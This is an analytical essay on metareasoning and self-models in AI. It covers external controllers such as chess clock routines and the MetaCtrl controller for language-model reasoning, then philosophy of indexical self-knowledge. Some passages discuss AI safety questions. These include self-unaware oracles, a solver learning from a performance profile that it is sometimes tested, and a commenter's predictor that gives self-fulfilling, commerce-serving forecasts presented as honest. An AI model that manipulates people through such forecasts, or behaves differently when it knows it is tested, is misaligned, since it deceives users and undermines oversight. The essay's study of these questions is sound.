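Here *P* is the true probability that an action in one state leads to another state, and *P̂* is the estimate. The agent can handle goals with up to *n* sub-goals, and its success rate is at most a proportion δ below the best possible. For a transition with a probability of 0.5, the estimate is accurate to within 0.1 if the agent achieves the best possible success rate on goals with up to 51 sub-goals. The estimate is more accurate if the agent can handle goals with more sub-goals.

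Richens and colleagues assume that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the transition probabilities don't change. They also assume that the agent sees the whole state and acts without randomness. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes these last two assumptions, though for agents that act randomly the proof needs δ to be below one half. Acting randomly therefore doesn't let an agent avoid encoding its environment.

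If the controller is the agent and the solver is its environment, these theorems seem to imply that a good controller must contain a model of the solver. But most controllers don't meet the theorems' conditions. They have a single goal, such as getting a good answer with little computation, while the theorem assumes an agent that can pursue many goals. And within a single problem, a controller that has stopped the solver usually can't return to the earlier state, which violates the assumption that every state is reachable from every other.

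Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent only pursues goals that its very next action must achieve, its choices can be perfect and still reveal nothing about the environment's probabilities. The need for a model thus comes from the range and length of the goals. A controller that had to steer a solver through whatever sequence of intermediate results a user asked for would have to encode a good deal about how the solver responds, but a clock routine would not.

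### Control without an explicit model

Some controllers work well without a performance profile. Svegliato, Sharma and Zilberstein object in *A Model-Free Approach to Meta-Level Control of Anytime Algorithms* that building a profile requires running the solver on thousands of problems in advance. The profile is reliable only if the solver's settings, the mix of problems and the computer's available memory and processing power stay the same. Their controller instead learns while it is being used.

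At regular intervals, the controller observes the quality of the current solution and the time used, then chooses to continue or stop. If it continues, it receives a reward equal to the change in overall utility, which rises with quality and falls with time. Stopping earns no further reward. The controller begins with random choices and gradually learns which ones earn the most reward. It is *model-free* in the sense that it never tries to predict the quality of the next solution.

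One study compared a model-free controller with a controller that plans using a profile of the solver. The test problems included finding short tours through a set of cities, and the study measured how much of the best achievable utility each controller lost. On the tours, the profile-based controller lost between 9.0 and 15.3 percent. After practice on 5,000 problems, versions of the model-free controller that stored what they had learned as a smooth function of quality and time lost between 2.3 and 6.8 percent. Versions that kept a separate entry for each combination of quality and time usually did worse than the profile-based controller, losing up to 26.4 percent. So dropping the profile can improve control, but only with a suitable way of generalising from experience.

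For each quality and time, this controller stores an estimate of how much utility the agent will gain by continuing. Because stopping earns nothing, that estimate is the value of computation. The controller therefore still has a performance model of the solver, even though it does not predict what the solver will do next.

A model-free controller can't reuse its information for a different purpose. In the route-planning example, continuing was worth 0.02. If the time penalty doubles to 0.06 per second, a controller with the profile can subtract the new penalty from the expected gain of 0.05 and find that continuing now loses 0.01. A model-free controller has only the combined figure of 0.02, so it will keep going until it has learned a new value from experience. This fits the results of Wentworth and of Richens and colleagues, in which an explicit model becomes necessary as the range of tasks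 widens.

Model-based and model-free control also differ less in practice than one would expect from their names. *Learning When to Quit* (2021) trains both kinds for robot motion planning on the same recorded performance profiles. The model-based method learns how the profile tends to develop and then calculates when to stop, while the model-free method trains a neural network to make the stopping decision directly. Svegliato et al. (2018), in *Meta-Level Control of Anytime Algorithms with Online Performance Prediction*, explicitly predict the rest of a run from its progress so far, which removes the need for advance preparation.

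Designers can also work out in advance what a controller should do and build in only the conclusions. Russell and Wefald call this *compilation*, which turns one type of knowledge into another that produces the same decisions faster. In the extreme case Furcy describes, the agent has only rules that match its inputs directly to actions. The clock routines in Crafty and Stockfish are close to this. The developers understand how the search behaves, but the routines contain only a few thresholds and multipliers.

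A compiled rule of this kind works only as long as the solver doesn't change. Stockfish's clock routine could not detect that its settings no longer suited the search, so the developers had to. They don't need a full theory of the search, because they can try different settings and keep those that win games. The test games then provide the information about the solver that a theory would have. Except by luck, choosing good settings requires such information, even if the running controller never contains a model of the solver.

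In *Review of Metareasoning*, Ernest Davis raises a more basic doubt about whether such rules count as metareasoning. His example is Deep Thought, a chess computer that examined selected positions more deeply than the rest. Playing moves is the ground level, evaluating the tree of positions is the object level, and choosing which positions to examine more deeply is the meta-level, so the program exactly fits the scheme of Cox and Raja, who edited the collection under review. The same could be said of much of computer science, including software that chooses the order of steps in a database query. Hardly anyone calls this metareasoning, and Davis asks what separates it from the work in the collection.

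Defining metareasoning broadly, to include controllers that don't explicitly represent the solver, is more helpful for judging the external-controller design because it leaves open how much a given controller has to represent about the solver. A clock routine, for example, has to represent very little. A narrower definition would make it true by definition that metareasoning needs a model of the solver, but it would exclude many effective controllers.

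### How much MetaCtrl knows about any one solver

Wen and colleagues trained *MetaCtrl*, the external controller for language models introduced earlier, with one solver and then used it unchanged on others. This makes it a good test of how far control depends on knowing a particular solver. During training, the controller, a language model with 4 billion parameters, steered a solver with 7 billion parameters through 7,500 mathematics problems.

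Each of its four instructions except "continue" inserts a sentence into the solver's reasoning. For "think faster", the sentence is a request for only the essential derivation, without repetition. None of the sentences mentions the problem, so the same instructions work for any question.

For each problem, Wen and colleagues ran the controller and solver eight times and compared the results. A wrong answer scored −1 whatever its length. A correct one scored 1, plus a bonus of up to 0.5 for being short relative to the other correct answers. If three runs gave correct answers after 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), they would score 1.5, 1.25 and 1. When Wen and colleagues doubled the maximum bonus, answers became shorter still, but accuracy fell below that of the solver alone on four of the five tests in this comparison.

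The controller learned, in large part, not to intervene. Before training, on the hardest problems in a standard mathematics test, it chose "think faster" 86.9 percent of the time and "continue" 0.6 percent. After training, it chose "continue" 77.2 percent of the time. It also told the solver to stop in 5 percent of decisions on hard problems, compared with 15 percent on easy ones.

General knowledge about reasoning did not make up for a lack of this training. Wen and colleagues tried several much larger language models as controllers without training them for the job. With the most accurate of these on average, the 552-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the solver averaged 55.2 percent across five tests, compared with 58.0 percent with no controller and 62.8 percent with *MetaCtrl*. The larger models had no experience of how a solver responds to being hurried, and they tended to cut reasoning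 short on problems that needed it.

That experience came from one solver, but it carried over to others. Four of the solvers took the same four tests, three in mathematics and one in science. Averaged over those tests, the results were:

| Solver | Accuracy alone (%) | Accuracy with *MetaCtrl* (%) | Reduction in length (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (used in training) | 54.2 | 59.9 | 52 |
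| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 50.3 | 54.1 | 54 |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.0 | 70.5 | 50 |
| Qwen3-14B | 71.0 | 74.1 | 54 |

The reduction in length was about the same for every solver. Accuracy rose most for the solver used in training, by 5.7 points, compared with 3.8 for the Llama-based model, which is the best comparison because it is of similar size and ability. This is weak evidence that some of the controller's knowledge is specific to the training solver, because almost all of the difference comes from AIME 2024, a competition paper with only 30 questions, on which the training solver improved by about two questions and the Llama-based model not at all. On the other three tests, the training solver gained 5.4 points and the Llama-based model 5.1. Although the controller had trained only on mathematics, it also worked on programming problems, where it raised the training solver's accuracy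 from 38.4 to 42.3 percent and shortened its output by 72 percent.

Most of what *MetaCtrl* stores seems to concern a kind of solver that writes out long reasoning and often continues after it has found the answer. These solvers have a lot in common; the two DeepSeek models, for instance, both learned to reason from the output of the same larger model. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether the controller could steer a system that reasons in some other way. It could not help a chess search, which produces no text for it to read.

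The controller also gets information about the particular solver by reading its reasoning as it works. When Wen and colleagues replaced Qwen3-8B with the larger Qwen3-14B, the controller intervened in fewer decisions on AIME (13.2 percent, down from 18.1) and more on the science test (38.1 percent, up from 34.2). The controller's weights were the same in both cases, so the change came from what it read. A controller can thus manage with a general model of how such solvers behave if the monitoring signal carries enough information about the particular one. *MetaCtrl*'s signal includes everything the solver writes, far more than the few numbers a clock routine receives.

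### Training the value of computation into the solver

The alternative is to have no separate controller and teach the solver itself when further reasoning is worthwhile. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, did this with a reward modelled on the value of computation:

reward = log π(y | z, x) − log π(y | x) − γ · l(z)

Here *x* is the question, *y* the correct answer and *z* a passage of reasoning. The first two terms measure how much the reasoning raises the probability π that the model assigns to the correct answer. If the probability rises from 0.2 to 0.8, for example, the difference between these terms is log 4, or about 1.39. The last term is a penalty equal to the length of the reasoning, *l(z)*, multiplied by a constant γ. The probabilities come from the model being trained, so no other model is needed to estimate how useful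 the reasoning was.

In each round of training, the model wrote four passages of reasoning for every question. De Sabbata and colleagues kept those that scored above the average for their question, trained the model on them, and repeated the process five times. They compared the result with STaR, an established method that trains a model on any reasoning that leads to the right answer, regardless of length. With an 8-billion-parameter model, average accuracy was 63.5 percent, compared with 61.9 for STaR, and the reasoning was 32 percent shorter. With a 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 50.1 percent, compared with 47.4, and the reasoning was 23 percent shorter. The accuracy gains are small relative to the margins of error, but the reductions in length are clear.

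The trained models also wrote less on questions that the original model could answer without any reasoning, and the difference in length between easy and hard questions was greater than with STaR. To do this, a model must respond to something that indicates whether reasoning will help it. That could be a sense of its own ability or a feature of the question, such as whether it involves arithmetic, that an outside observer could use just as well.

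Wen and colleagues kept their solver fixed partly because retraining a solver to manage its own effort can impair its problem-solving and has to be repeated for every new solver. Retraining also leaves no separate controller to remove, which is a drawback for anyone who wants the solver to remain without a self-model. In De Sabbata and colleagues' models, the same weights answer the question and determine how much reasoning to write, whereas *MetaCtrl* can be switched off and the solver then reasons exactly as it did before.

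## What makes a model a model of oneself

*MetaCtrl*'s controller stores information about how reasoning models behave, and the controller is itself a language model. Whether any of that information counts as a self-model depends on what the term requires. The usual definition contains three conditions:

- *Subject matter*: the model is about the system's own processing.
- *Identification*: the system takes the model's subject to be itself.
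- *Use*: the system uses the model to guide its own behaviour.

Each of the three conditions can hold without the others. A program that records its own errors in a file it never reads meets only the condition on subject matter. A man who believes he is Napoleon but never acts on the belief meets only the condition on identification, since the biographies he has read are about someone else. A chess player who chooses moves by studying an opponent's habits meets only the condition on use.

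### Information about a process, and its use

The error file carries information about the program even if nothing reads it. Shea, Boldt and colleagues draw a similar distinction for brains in *Supra-personal cognitive control and metacognition*. *Metacognitive information* is anything that correlates with a property of a mental process. A *metacognitive representation* stands for such a property. Information becomes a metacognitive representation when the brain represents it and uses it for control.

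One example is a group of neurons in the visual cortex that responds to a line. The neurons' average firing rate represents the line's length. The variance of their firing rates shows how closely the neurons agree, and so how reliable the estimate is. If nothing in the brain responds to the variance, it only carries information about reliability. If the brain uses the variance to decide how much weight to give the estimate, the variance represents the estimate's reliability.

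Suppose the visual estimate of an object's length is 10 centimetres and the estimate from touch is 12, with variances of 1 and 4. A brain that weights each estimate by the inverse of its variance gives sight four-fifths of the weight and arrives at 10.4. In poor light, the variance for sight rises to 4, the weights become equal, and the answer becomes 11, although neither estimate has changed. A brain that ignored the variance would give the same answer in good and poor light.

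Correlation alone is a very weak requirement, because almost every part of a machine carries some information about its processing. A processor's temperature, for example, correlates with how hard a program is working. Control doesn't always need a metacognitive representation. Someone may abandon a crossword because dinner is ready, which has nothing to do with how the crossword is going. Shea and colleagues therefore count only some forms of control as metacognition.

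None of this requires identification. People slow down after errors they don't know they have made, and one neurological patient adapted to a task's difficulty without consciously experiencing effort. Processes like these can work without any notion of "I" because they have access only to signals from one head, so there is no doubt about whose signals they are.

The doubt arises when signals pass between people. Pairs who judge a faint image together do better if they tell each other how confident they are, because they can then give more weight to the more confident observer's judgment. A report of confidence helps only if the listener attributes it to the right person.

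### The shopper and the two gods

Perry (1979), in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. The trail grew thicker with each lap. Eventually Perry realised he was the shopper, stopped, and rearranged the sack in his own cart.

Perry had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped only when he came to believe "I am making a mess". "I" is an *indexical*, a word like "now" or "here" whose reference depends on who says it, when and where. Perry calls "I" essential because no other description of him explains why he stopped. Even the belief that John Perry was making a mess would not have stopped him if he had forgotten that he was John Perry.

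In a variant of the story, there are mirrors at the ends of the aisle. Perry sees his reflection, takes it for the other shopper, and correctly believes that the man he sees is making a mess. This belief is about Perry and guides his actions, but it makes him push his cart faster. Accurate information about oneself can lead to the wrong action if one doesn't recognize that it is about oneself.

People can also have reason to act differently on the same facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) retells another of Perry's examples, in which a bear attacks one of two hikers. Both believe the same things about who is under attack, yet the one being attacked curls into a ball and the other runs for help.

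Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, describes an extreme case in which two gods know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, while the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is, and neither could learn it from further facts about the world, because he already knows them all.

Lewis concludes that believing something doesn't always mean accepting a *proposition*, which he defines as a set of possible worlds. He proposes that believing something means ascribing a property to oneself. A god who found out which of the two he was would ascribe to himself the property of living on the tallest mountain, which the other god lacks. Lewis compares knowledge of the world without knowledge of one's place in it to a portable map that is accurate but incomplete, because it has no dot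 marking its own location.

He also explains how someone can escape this kind of ignorance. Rudolf Lingens, another of Perry's characters, is an amnesiac lost in a library at Stanford, where he reads a biography of himself without recognising its subject. More reading alone will not tell him who he is, because he needs at least one piece of self-locating knowledge to start from. He has such knowledge, since he knows what he can see around him at that moment. If he reads that exactly one person is in that perceptual situation, and that this person is Lingens, he can work out who he is.

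Some philosophers doubt that indexical thought is special. In *The Inessential Indexical* (2013), Cappelen and Dever set out to show that the whole topic is an illusion, but Perry (2022), in *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, maintains that there are essential indexicals in the sense he intended. Ball, in *Can There Be Indexical Thoughts*, argues that if thinking is computation over representations, no thought can be indexical. Even if Ball is right, something changed when Perry stopped his cart. The equivalent in a machine could be a link from one entry in its model of the world to the code that controls its own actions, without an inner word for "I".

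### Which messages a chat model treats as its own

Researchers can measure a narrow form of identification in language models. A chat model receives a conversation as a series of messages, each labeled as coming from the assistant (the model itself), the user, or the system (usually the operator's standing instructions). In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) put the same short, neutral text under each label and compared the results in 25 models.

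They first looked for a *self-index*, a pattern of internal activity that distinguishes the assistant version of the text from the other two, and found one in thirteen models. They then asked each model who had written the message. Only seven answered "you" clearly more often for messages under the assistant label than for the others, and all seven had a self-index. If the two abilities were unrelated, the probability of this overlap would be 0.004.

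Li and colleagues edited the internal activity that carries the index. When they gave a model's own message the values of a user's message, the model almost entirely stopped claiming the message as its own. When they did the reverse, models began to claim the user's message, though the strength of the effect varied widely. Random edits of the same size had little effect.

The edits also affected how models played a game in which they were never asked who wrote a message. In one message, the writer says they have chosen a secret number. If the model wrote that message, it should wait for a guess, and if the user wrote it, the model should guess. Among the models that could play, the edits shifted which role they took, and only in the predicted direction. Two models recognised their own messages when asked but could not use that recognition to choose the right role in the game.

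This is a limited kind of identification. The model did not have to be the real author of the text under the assistant label, so the test shows which messages a model treats as its own, not whether it recognises its own work. The result also depends on formatting. One model's template adds an empty block to assistant messages, and when the model answered without written reasoning, leaving out that block reduced its rate of claiming them from 79 to 10 percent. Treating a message as one's own also requires much less than recognising oneself in a news story.

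### A machine that reads about itself

Byrnes's proposal would keep a machine permanently in the shopper's original position. *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* defines a self-unaware system as one whose model of the world does not specially flag the system itself, any part of it, or any of its effects. Such a system may have information about itself, but it must treat that information like information about anything else.

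Byrnes imagines such a machine running on a supercomputer in Mexico and reading news stories about an AI project on that same supercomputer. It adds the project to its model of the world but does not conclude that the project is "me". Later it describes a cure for cancer, and the newspapers fill with stories about the oracle in Mexico. To predict the news, the machine now needs a model of how the oracle behaves, and it may read its own source code. If someone then asks how scientists will probably cure Alzheimer's disease, it might answer that the scientists in Mexico will learn the treatment from their oracle.

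The machine's model of itself could be quite detailed, but it will be imperfect, because a perfect one would have to contain a simulation of the machine, which would contain another simulation, and so on without end. The model meets the condition on subject matter, and the machine uses it to make predictions, but identification is missing.

Byrnes maintains that no amount of third-person information can produce a first-person perspective. Lewis's example of the gods supports this, but the Lingens example shows its limit. A machine that represents even one fact about its own position, such as which input it is receiving, can use that fact to start working out which thing in the world it is. Byrnes mentions that a *race condition*, a bug that makes a program's results depend on chance differences in hardware timing, could introduce such a fact by leaking information about the physical machine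 into its model of the world.

He also withdrew two of his examples. One was any program that takes an input, performs a fixed computation and gives an output. The other was an idealised predictor that searches all possible programs for the one that best fits the contents of the internet. The program it finds may be self-aware even if the search is not. A commenter thought that Byrnes's more realistic examples, including a descendant of the language model GPT-2, would also build self-models, because knowing that one affects the world often helps to predict it. The commenter saw no way to tell in advance which systems would do so.

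### The Dualist Predict-O-Matic

*The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (John_Maxwell, 2019) argues that learning algorithms are self-unaware by default. The post responds to researcher Abram Demski's story about the Predict-O-Matic, a machine that can predict almost anything. A learning algorithm given data about itself looks for patterns in that data as it would in any other. The post calls such a system a dualist because it treats itself and its environment as separate. To have an "ego", the system would need special code to find itself in its model of the world and treat that entry differently. The post offered $100 to the first reader who could clearly explain how a dualist predictor might go wrong.

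The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger disagreed about the default. Training tends to favour simple models. If a predictor's data forces it to model itself, it will hold much of the same information twice, in the machinery that makes its predictions and in its description of that machinery. Using the same machinery for both would be simpler, and Hubinger regards that sharing as the ego.

John_Maxwell answered that having a brain does not make someone a neuroscientist, and that a machine likewise has to learn about itself by observation. A second answer compared the case to staplers in an office. It is efficient to assume that they all work the same way, but that doesn't mean they are all the same stapler. This seems right, since someone can predict an identical twin's reactions by consulting their own without believing that they are the twin. Shared machinery gives a system an accurate model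 of itself, but recognizing that the model is of itself is a further step, though it may be a small one.

Lukas Finnveden thought the answer depended on training. If a predictor's forecasts change the events on which training then scores it, training will favour a predictor that takes its own influence into account, since its forecasts will more often come true. John_Maxwell replied that this was closer to training an agent by reward, which was not the design in the post. Finnveden agreed that a predictor trained only on fixed data and then left unchanged probably would not develop this way. Similarly, Li and colleagues suspect that the self-index forms when training rewards a model for keeping its own records apart from everything else. They have not tested this, but they found the index in one 27-billion-parameter model and not in two earlier models with the same architecture.

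Other replies described predictors that influence the world without any identification. In an example by Vanessa Kosoy, a machine forecasts either A or B. If it forecasts A, A happens 99 percent of the time, and if it forecasts B, B always happens. The machine assumes that its forecasts make no difference, and forecasts each outcome as often as it expects that outcome to occur. If it starts by forecasting A half the time, A happens 49.5 percent of the time. It then lowers its estimate and forecasts A less often, which makes A rarer still, until it always forecasts B.

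The commenter Bunthut imagined a predictor with a crude third-person model of itself, according to which "the metal box on the desk" makes self-fulfilling forecasts that increase the number of paperclips. Someone asks the predictor how likely their digital records are to survive for a century. The answer depends on how well the owner protects the records, which depends on the forecast. The predictor therefore works out which self-fulfilling answer would sell the most paper and paperclips, and gives that answer as its honest forecast. Its model of the box becomes accurate because the predictor relies on it. The model is about the predictor and determines what it does, but the predictor never represents the box as itself.

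### Competence knowledge and situational knowledge

In a comment on the same post, Byrnes distinguished self-awareness from introspection, which people often call self-awareness too. He used "self-awareness" only for a system's knowledge that it exists and can affect the world, which he said animals and simple robots have. *Introspection* is the further step of applying general concepts to one's own thinking, as in "Why am I thinking about that? I seem to have an associative memory!"

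He expected any self-aware system with a deep general understanding of the world to develop introspection too. It would notice that its own thoughts resemble those of others, much as physicists noticed that planets and apples fall in the same way. John_Maxwell suggested that self-awareness might also differ from awareness that one can affect the universe.

A slightly different division is more useful for an external controller. *Competence knowledge* is knowledge of what a solver can do, how well and at what cost. One example is knowing that a solver gets nine out of ten long multiplications right within two seconds and improves little after five seconds. Anyone can state this in the third person without losing anything, and a controller can act on it without a concept of "I". Competence knowledge requires much less than Byrnes's introspection, because a performance profile is enough, without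 an explanation of why the solver performs as it does.

*Situational knowledge* is a system's knowledge that it exists, what it is, where it runs and how its outputs affect the world. This does require identification. The machine in Mexico has the relevant facts about "the oracle", including its location and its effect on medicine, but it lacks situational knowledge because it does not connect those facts to itself.

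The two kinds of knowledge can share content, so a designer can't sort facts into them by topic alone. Suppose a performance profile lists a solver's accuracy separately for laboratory tests and for work with real customers. For the controller, this is competence knowledge, but a solver that read the profile and recognised itself would learn that it is sometimes tested.

Byrnes argues from self-awareness to introspection. The external-controller design depends more on the reverse, whether detailed knowledge of competence tends to turn into situational knowledge. Hubinger's point about shared machinery is the closest to an argument that it does, but it applies to a system that models itself, not one that models a separate solver.

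Philosophers disagree about whether a representation's subject matter and use are enough to make it introspective. François Kammerer and Keith Frankish define introspection as a process in which a system represents its own current mental states in a way that lets it use the information to control its behaviour. Zakharova, in *Missing the Subject*, objects that this describes only self-monitoring, which is common in systems that clearly don't introspect. On her view, an introspecting system must represent the states as its own, in a way that leaves no room for error about whose they are. Someone who feels a pain can't wonder whether it is another person's, as Perry could when he saw his reflection and didn't realise it was his own.

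The same disagreement could arise over "self-model", and much of it would be about what the word means. The clock routine in a chess program works the same way under either definition. Asking which of the three conditions each component meets is more useful for judging a design.

### Four hard cases

A tennis coach may know better than the player that the player's backhand fails when she is tired. The coach's knowledge is about someone else. If the coach calls out "your backhand is going", the player learns from the word "your" that the backhand is hers, and she now has a self-model that meets all three conditions. If the coach only signals her to play more forehands, she can obey without learning anything about her backhand. The player can also inform the coach, as in Shea and colleagues' account of shared confidence. She must already have some self-model to say "I'm tired", but she doesn't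 need one if the coach just watches her.

A timer that ends every search after two seconds measures time, and would show the same reading if the search had crashed. It controls the search without representing it. The engineer who chose the limit knows that two seconds is usually enough. Stockfish's rule about a move that stays the same for ten iterations uses a count that depends on what the search is doing, and the program uses that count for control. By Shea and colleagues' definition, this makes the count a metacognitive representation. Neither the timer nor the Stockfish rule identifies anything as itself, and whether the chess program as a whole models itself is a separate question.

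A controller that reads a solver's written reasoning gets both statements about the problem, such as "the remainder is 7", and evidence about the solver, such as the same calculation appearing three times. A remark that a step seems doubtful works much like a person's report of confidence. The controller's resulting model is about the solver, so it lacks the subject matter of a self-model. But solvers often write in the first person, and a controller that is also a chat model has to keep track of whose "I" it is reading. Li and colleagues' results suggest that its ability to do so could depend on formatting. If engineers put the solver's text under the controller's assistant label, some models would treat the text as their own, and the controller would falsely identify the solver as itself.

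If a controller runs on a copy of the solver's weights, and those weights encode the information that the model is poor at long division, the information is true of both copies. Perry distinguishes a *belief state* from what someone believes by being in it. All the shoppers who are ready to say "I am making a mess" are in the same belief state, but each has a belief about a different person. Likewise, two copies that both represent "I am poor at long division" are in the same belief state, but each has a belief about itself, and both beliefs are correct.

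The copies can't both be right about "I am the one solving this problem". Lewis discusses a madman called Heimson who believes he is the philosopher David Hume. Heimson's head might match Hume's in every way relevant to what he believes, but only Hume would be right. Competence knowledge that depends only on the weights therefore remains true when someone copies them, while situational knowledge can become false. The controller could know everything about both copies and, like the two gods in Lewis's example, not know which one it is until it receives input that identifies it.

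## Whether an external controller removes, moves or copies the self-model

A controller can steer a solver using only competence knowledge about it. A critic of the external-controller design could reply that the knowledge is still in the machine and has merely changed its address. The critic's *relocation argument* has four premises:

1. To use limited computation well, a system must choose its computations case by case.
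2. Choosing them well requires information about what the solver's computations will do.
3. Some part of the system must carry that information.
4. Information that a system carries about its own processing, and uses to guide that processing, is the system's model of itself.

If all four are true, a system with an external controller still has a self-model, and the controller has only moved it.

Some systems do well without choosing a procedure for each case. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, by Russell and Subramanian, describes a mail-sorting machine that must read the address on each letter before the next letter arrives. Suppose it has three reading procedures, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and earn average rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If a new letter arrives every six seconds, the best program runs the five-second procedure every time. Russell and Subramanian prove that when the deadline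 is known, the best program always runs the single best procedure that finishes in time. The best program also runs a single procedure when each second of delay reduces the reward by a fixed amount.

However, their proof compares only programs that run a fixed sequence of procedures. A machine that could quickly tell printed addresses from handwritten ones might do better by choosing a procedure for each letter. Choosing case by case is therefore useful when problems differ in ways that the system can detect with little computation. Otherwise, a fixed rule may be just as good.

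The claim that the controller needs information about the solver is harder to dispute. The weaknesses of the good regulator theorem don't affect this claim, because the relocation argument requires only information, which may fall well short of a faithful model. Even a model-free controller stores an estimate of what the solver will gain by continuing.

A defender of compiled control could accept this but deny that the running system has to contain the information. The developers of a chess program know how its search behaves, while the clock routine contains only a few thresholds. A critic could correctly reply that the thresholds are also information about the search, but they contain very little of it.

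Most philosophical opponents would reject the last premise, which counts any information a system uses about itself as a self-model. Zakharova requires a system to represent its states as its own, and Byrnes allows that a self-unaware machine may have a detailed third-person model of itself. An opponent could also accept that the controller models the solver but deny that the model belongs to "the system" as a single thing.

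### Whose model it is

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*, argue that a person's beliefs can lie partly outside the person's head. In their example, Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes down what he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He decides to visit the Museum of Modern Art, finds in the notebook that it is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Inga, who has a normal memory, recalls the address and walks there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so Otto believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked it up. They also imagine a twin who is physically identical to Otto from the skin inwards but has mistakenly written "51st Street" in his notebook, and so walks to 51st Street.

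A controller's performance model affects a solver much as Otto's notebook affects Otto, since changing one number in the model can make an unchanged solver stop sooner. But Otto, unlike the solver, can read his notebook. Clark and Chalmers count the entry as his belief because he rarely acts without consulting the notebook, can get the information easily and accepts it automatically. He also consciously endorsed the entry in the past, though they are unsure whether this is necessary.

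The ignorant solver accepts every instruction automatically but can't look anything up, like a man whose wife keeps the directions in her notebook and only tells him when to turn. Clark and Chalmers think one partner's memory can hold the other's beliefs if there is enough trust, reliance and access. The solver has no access to the performance model, so by their conditions the model isn't the solver's.

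Clark and Chalmers's view supports attributing the self-model to the whole system. They regard Otto as a combination of a living body and external resources, and note that removing an external part makes the combination less competent, just as removing part of a brain would.

The standard objection comes from Adams and Aizawa, who accuse Clark in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* of a "coupling-constitution fallacy", inferring that one thing is part of another because the two interact closely. The neurons that lead to a muscle, for instance, are coupled to it but are not part of it. Zed Adams and Chauncey Maher, in *Cognitive Spread*, deny that the main argument for extended minds makes this mistake. But they still require more than close coupling, and propose that the system as a whole must take responsibility for the meaning of what it does.

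The accusation is less of a problem for a machine than for Otto. Otto existed before his notebook, so it takes an argument to show that the notebook has become part of him. Engineers build a solver and a controller as parts of one machine, so nobody has to infer that they belong to the same system from how closely they interact.

Adams and Aizawa also hold that a cognitive state must involve some content that doesn't come from social convention. An engineer's table of accuracy figures gets its meaning from convention, as a stop sign does, while a controller that learned from experience might not need such a convention. On this view, a machine with the engineer's table might have no *cognitive* model of itself, but the table would control the solver equally well.

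The other relevant debate is about John Searle's Chinese Room, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*. Searle imagines himself in a room, following English instructions for manipulating Chinese symbols. His written answers look like those of a Chinese speaker, but he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. According to the *systems reply*, Searle is only one part of a system that also includes the instructions, the database and his notes, and the whole system does understand Chinese. By the same reasoning, a system could know how well its solver performs even if the solver does not.

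Searle responded that he could memorise the instructions and the database, do all the calculations in his head and leave the room. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Jack Copeland objects that a whole can have an ability that its parts lack. David Cole and Ned Block argue that memorising everything would produce something like multiple personality, with one mind in Searle's head that understands Chinese and another that doesn't. In an exchange with Searle in The New York Review of Books, Daniel Dennett replied that nobody claims the larger system gives the man alone special powers.

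Searle's thought experiment can be adapted to the solver. Suppose the solver ran the controller's rules itself, using a table to look up the expected gain from another second of work by "process 7" and halting that process when the gain became too small. The solver would manage its effort as well as it did with an external controller, even if nothing in it represented that process 7 was the solver itself. Moving a performance model into the solver is therefore not enough to make that model first-person.

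The systems reply is also easier to accept here than in Searle's case. Understanding Chinese may take more than producing the right answers, but limiting a search with figures about how the search behaves is something that a chess program as a whole plainly does. Applying the three conditions for a self-model to each candidate gives this result:

| Candidate | Is the model about its own processing? | Does it use the model to guide its own behaviour? | Does it take the subject to be itself? |
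|---|---|---|---|
| Solver | It has no model | No | No |
| Controller | No, the model is about the solver | Yes, to choose instructions | No |
| Whole system | Yes | Yes | Only through its wiring |

No part of the system has to represent "I", but the control signal goes to the same solver that the model describes. This connection partly replaces the "I" in Perry's supermarket example, because information about one particular solver changes what that solver does. An engineer can easily break the connection by attaching the controller to a different solver. The model then describes one solver while the signal steers another, and the controller may be unable to detect the swap. Wen and colleagues made such swaps with *MetaCtrl*, and it kept working because the solvers were alike.

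### How much of the model moves

The critic concludes that a controller "only moves" the self-model, but the premises don't imply that the amount of self-knowledge stays the same, as this wording suggests. They require only enough information to choose computations, which may be much less than a solver would have if it managed itself. Depending on the design, the running machine may end up with almost no self-model, a smaller one in the controller, or one in the controller and another in the solver.

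A chess search with a two-second limit has almost no self-model. The search itself never contained one, and the knowledge used to choose the limit stays with the engineer.

Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, show how small a controller's model can be. In one of their examples, a solver approaches a complete answer quickly at first and then more slowly. If a complete answer is worth 1 and each second of delay costs *c*, the net value of stopping after *t* seconds is

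1 − e^(−kt) − ct

where *k* is the rate at which the solver improves its answer. The best time to stop is

t* = ln(k/c) / k

With *k* at 0.1 and *c* at 0.04, the controller should stop the solver after 9.16 seconds. If the situation becomes more urgent and *c* doubles to 0.08, it should stop the solver after 2.23 seconds. The controller adapts well to this change, and the only information it stores about the solver is the value of *k*, which doesn't include where the machine runs, who built it or what its answers are for.

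Attaching a controller to an already trained solver probably copies the self-model. Wen and colleagues left their solver's weights unchanged, so the solver kept anything it had learned about its own reasoning. The combined system therefore contains any self-model the solver already had, as well as the controller's model of the solver.

A solver can also acquire a new model of itself from its data. In *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, Byrnes recommends a way to do this. Operators who want to improve the machine could show it a mirror, tell it that the object in the mirror is "a Self-Unaware AI Oracle", and ask how scientists might improve such a system. They could also record the machine doing a calculation and give it the recording as input. The machine would then gain competence knowledge about itself in the third person.

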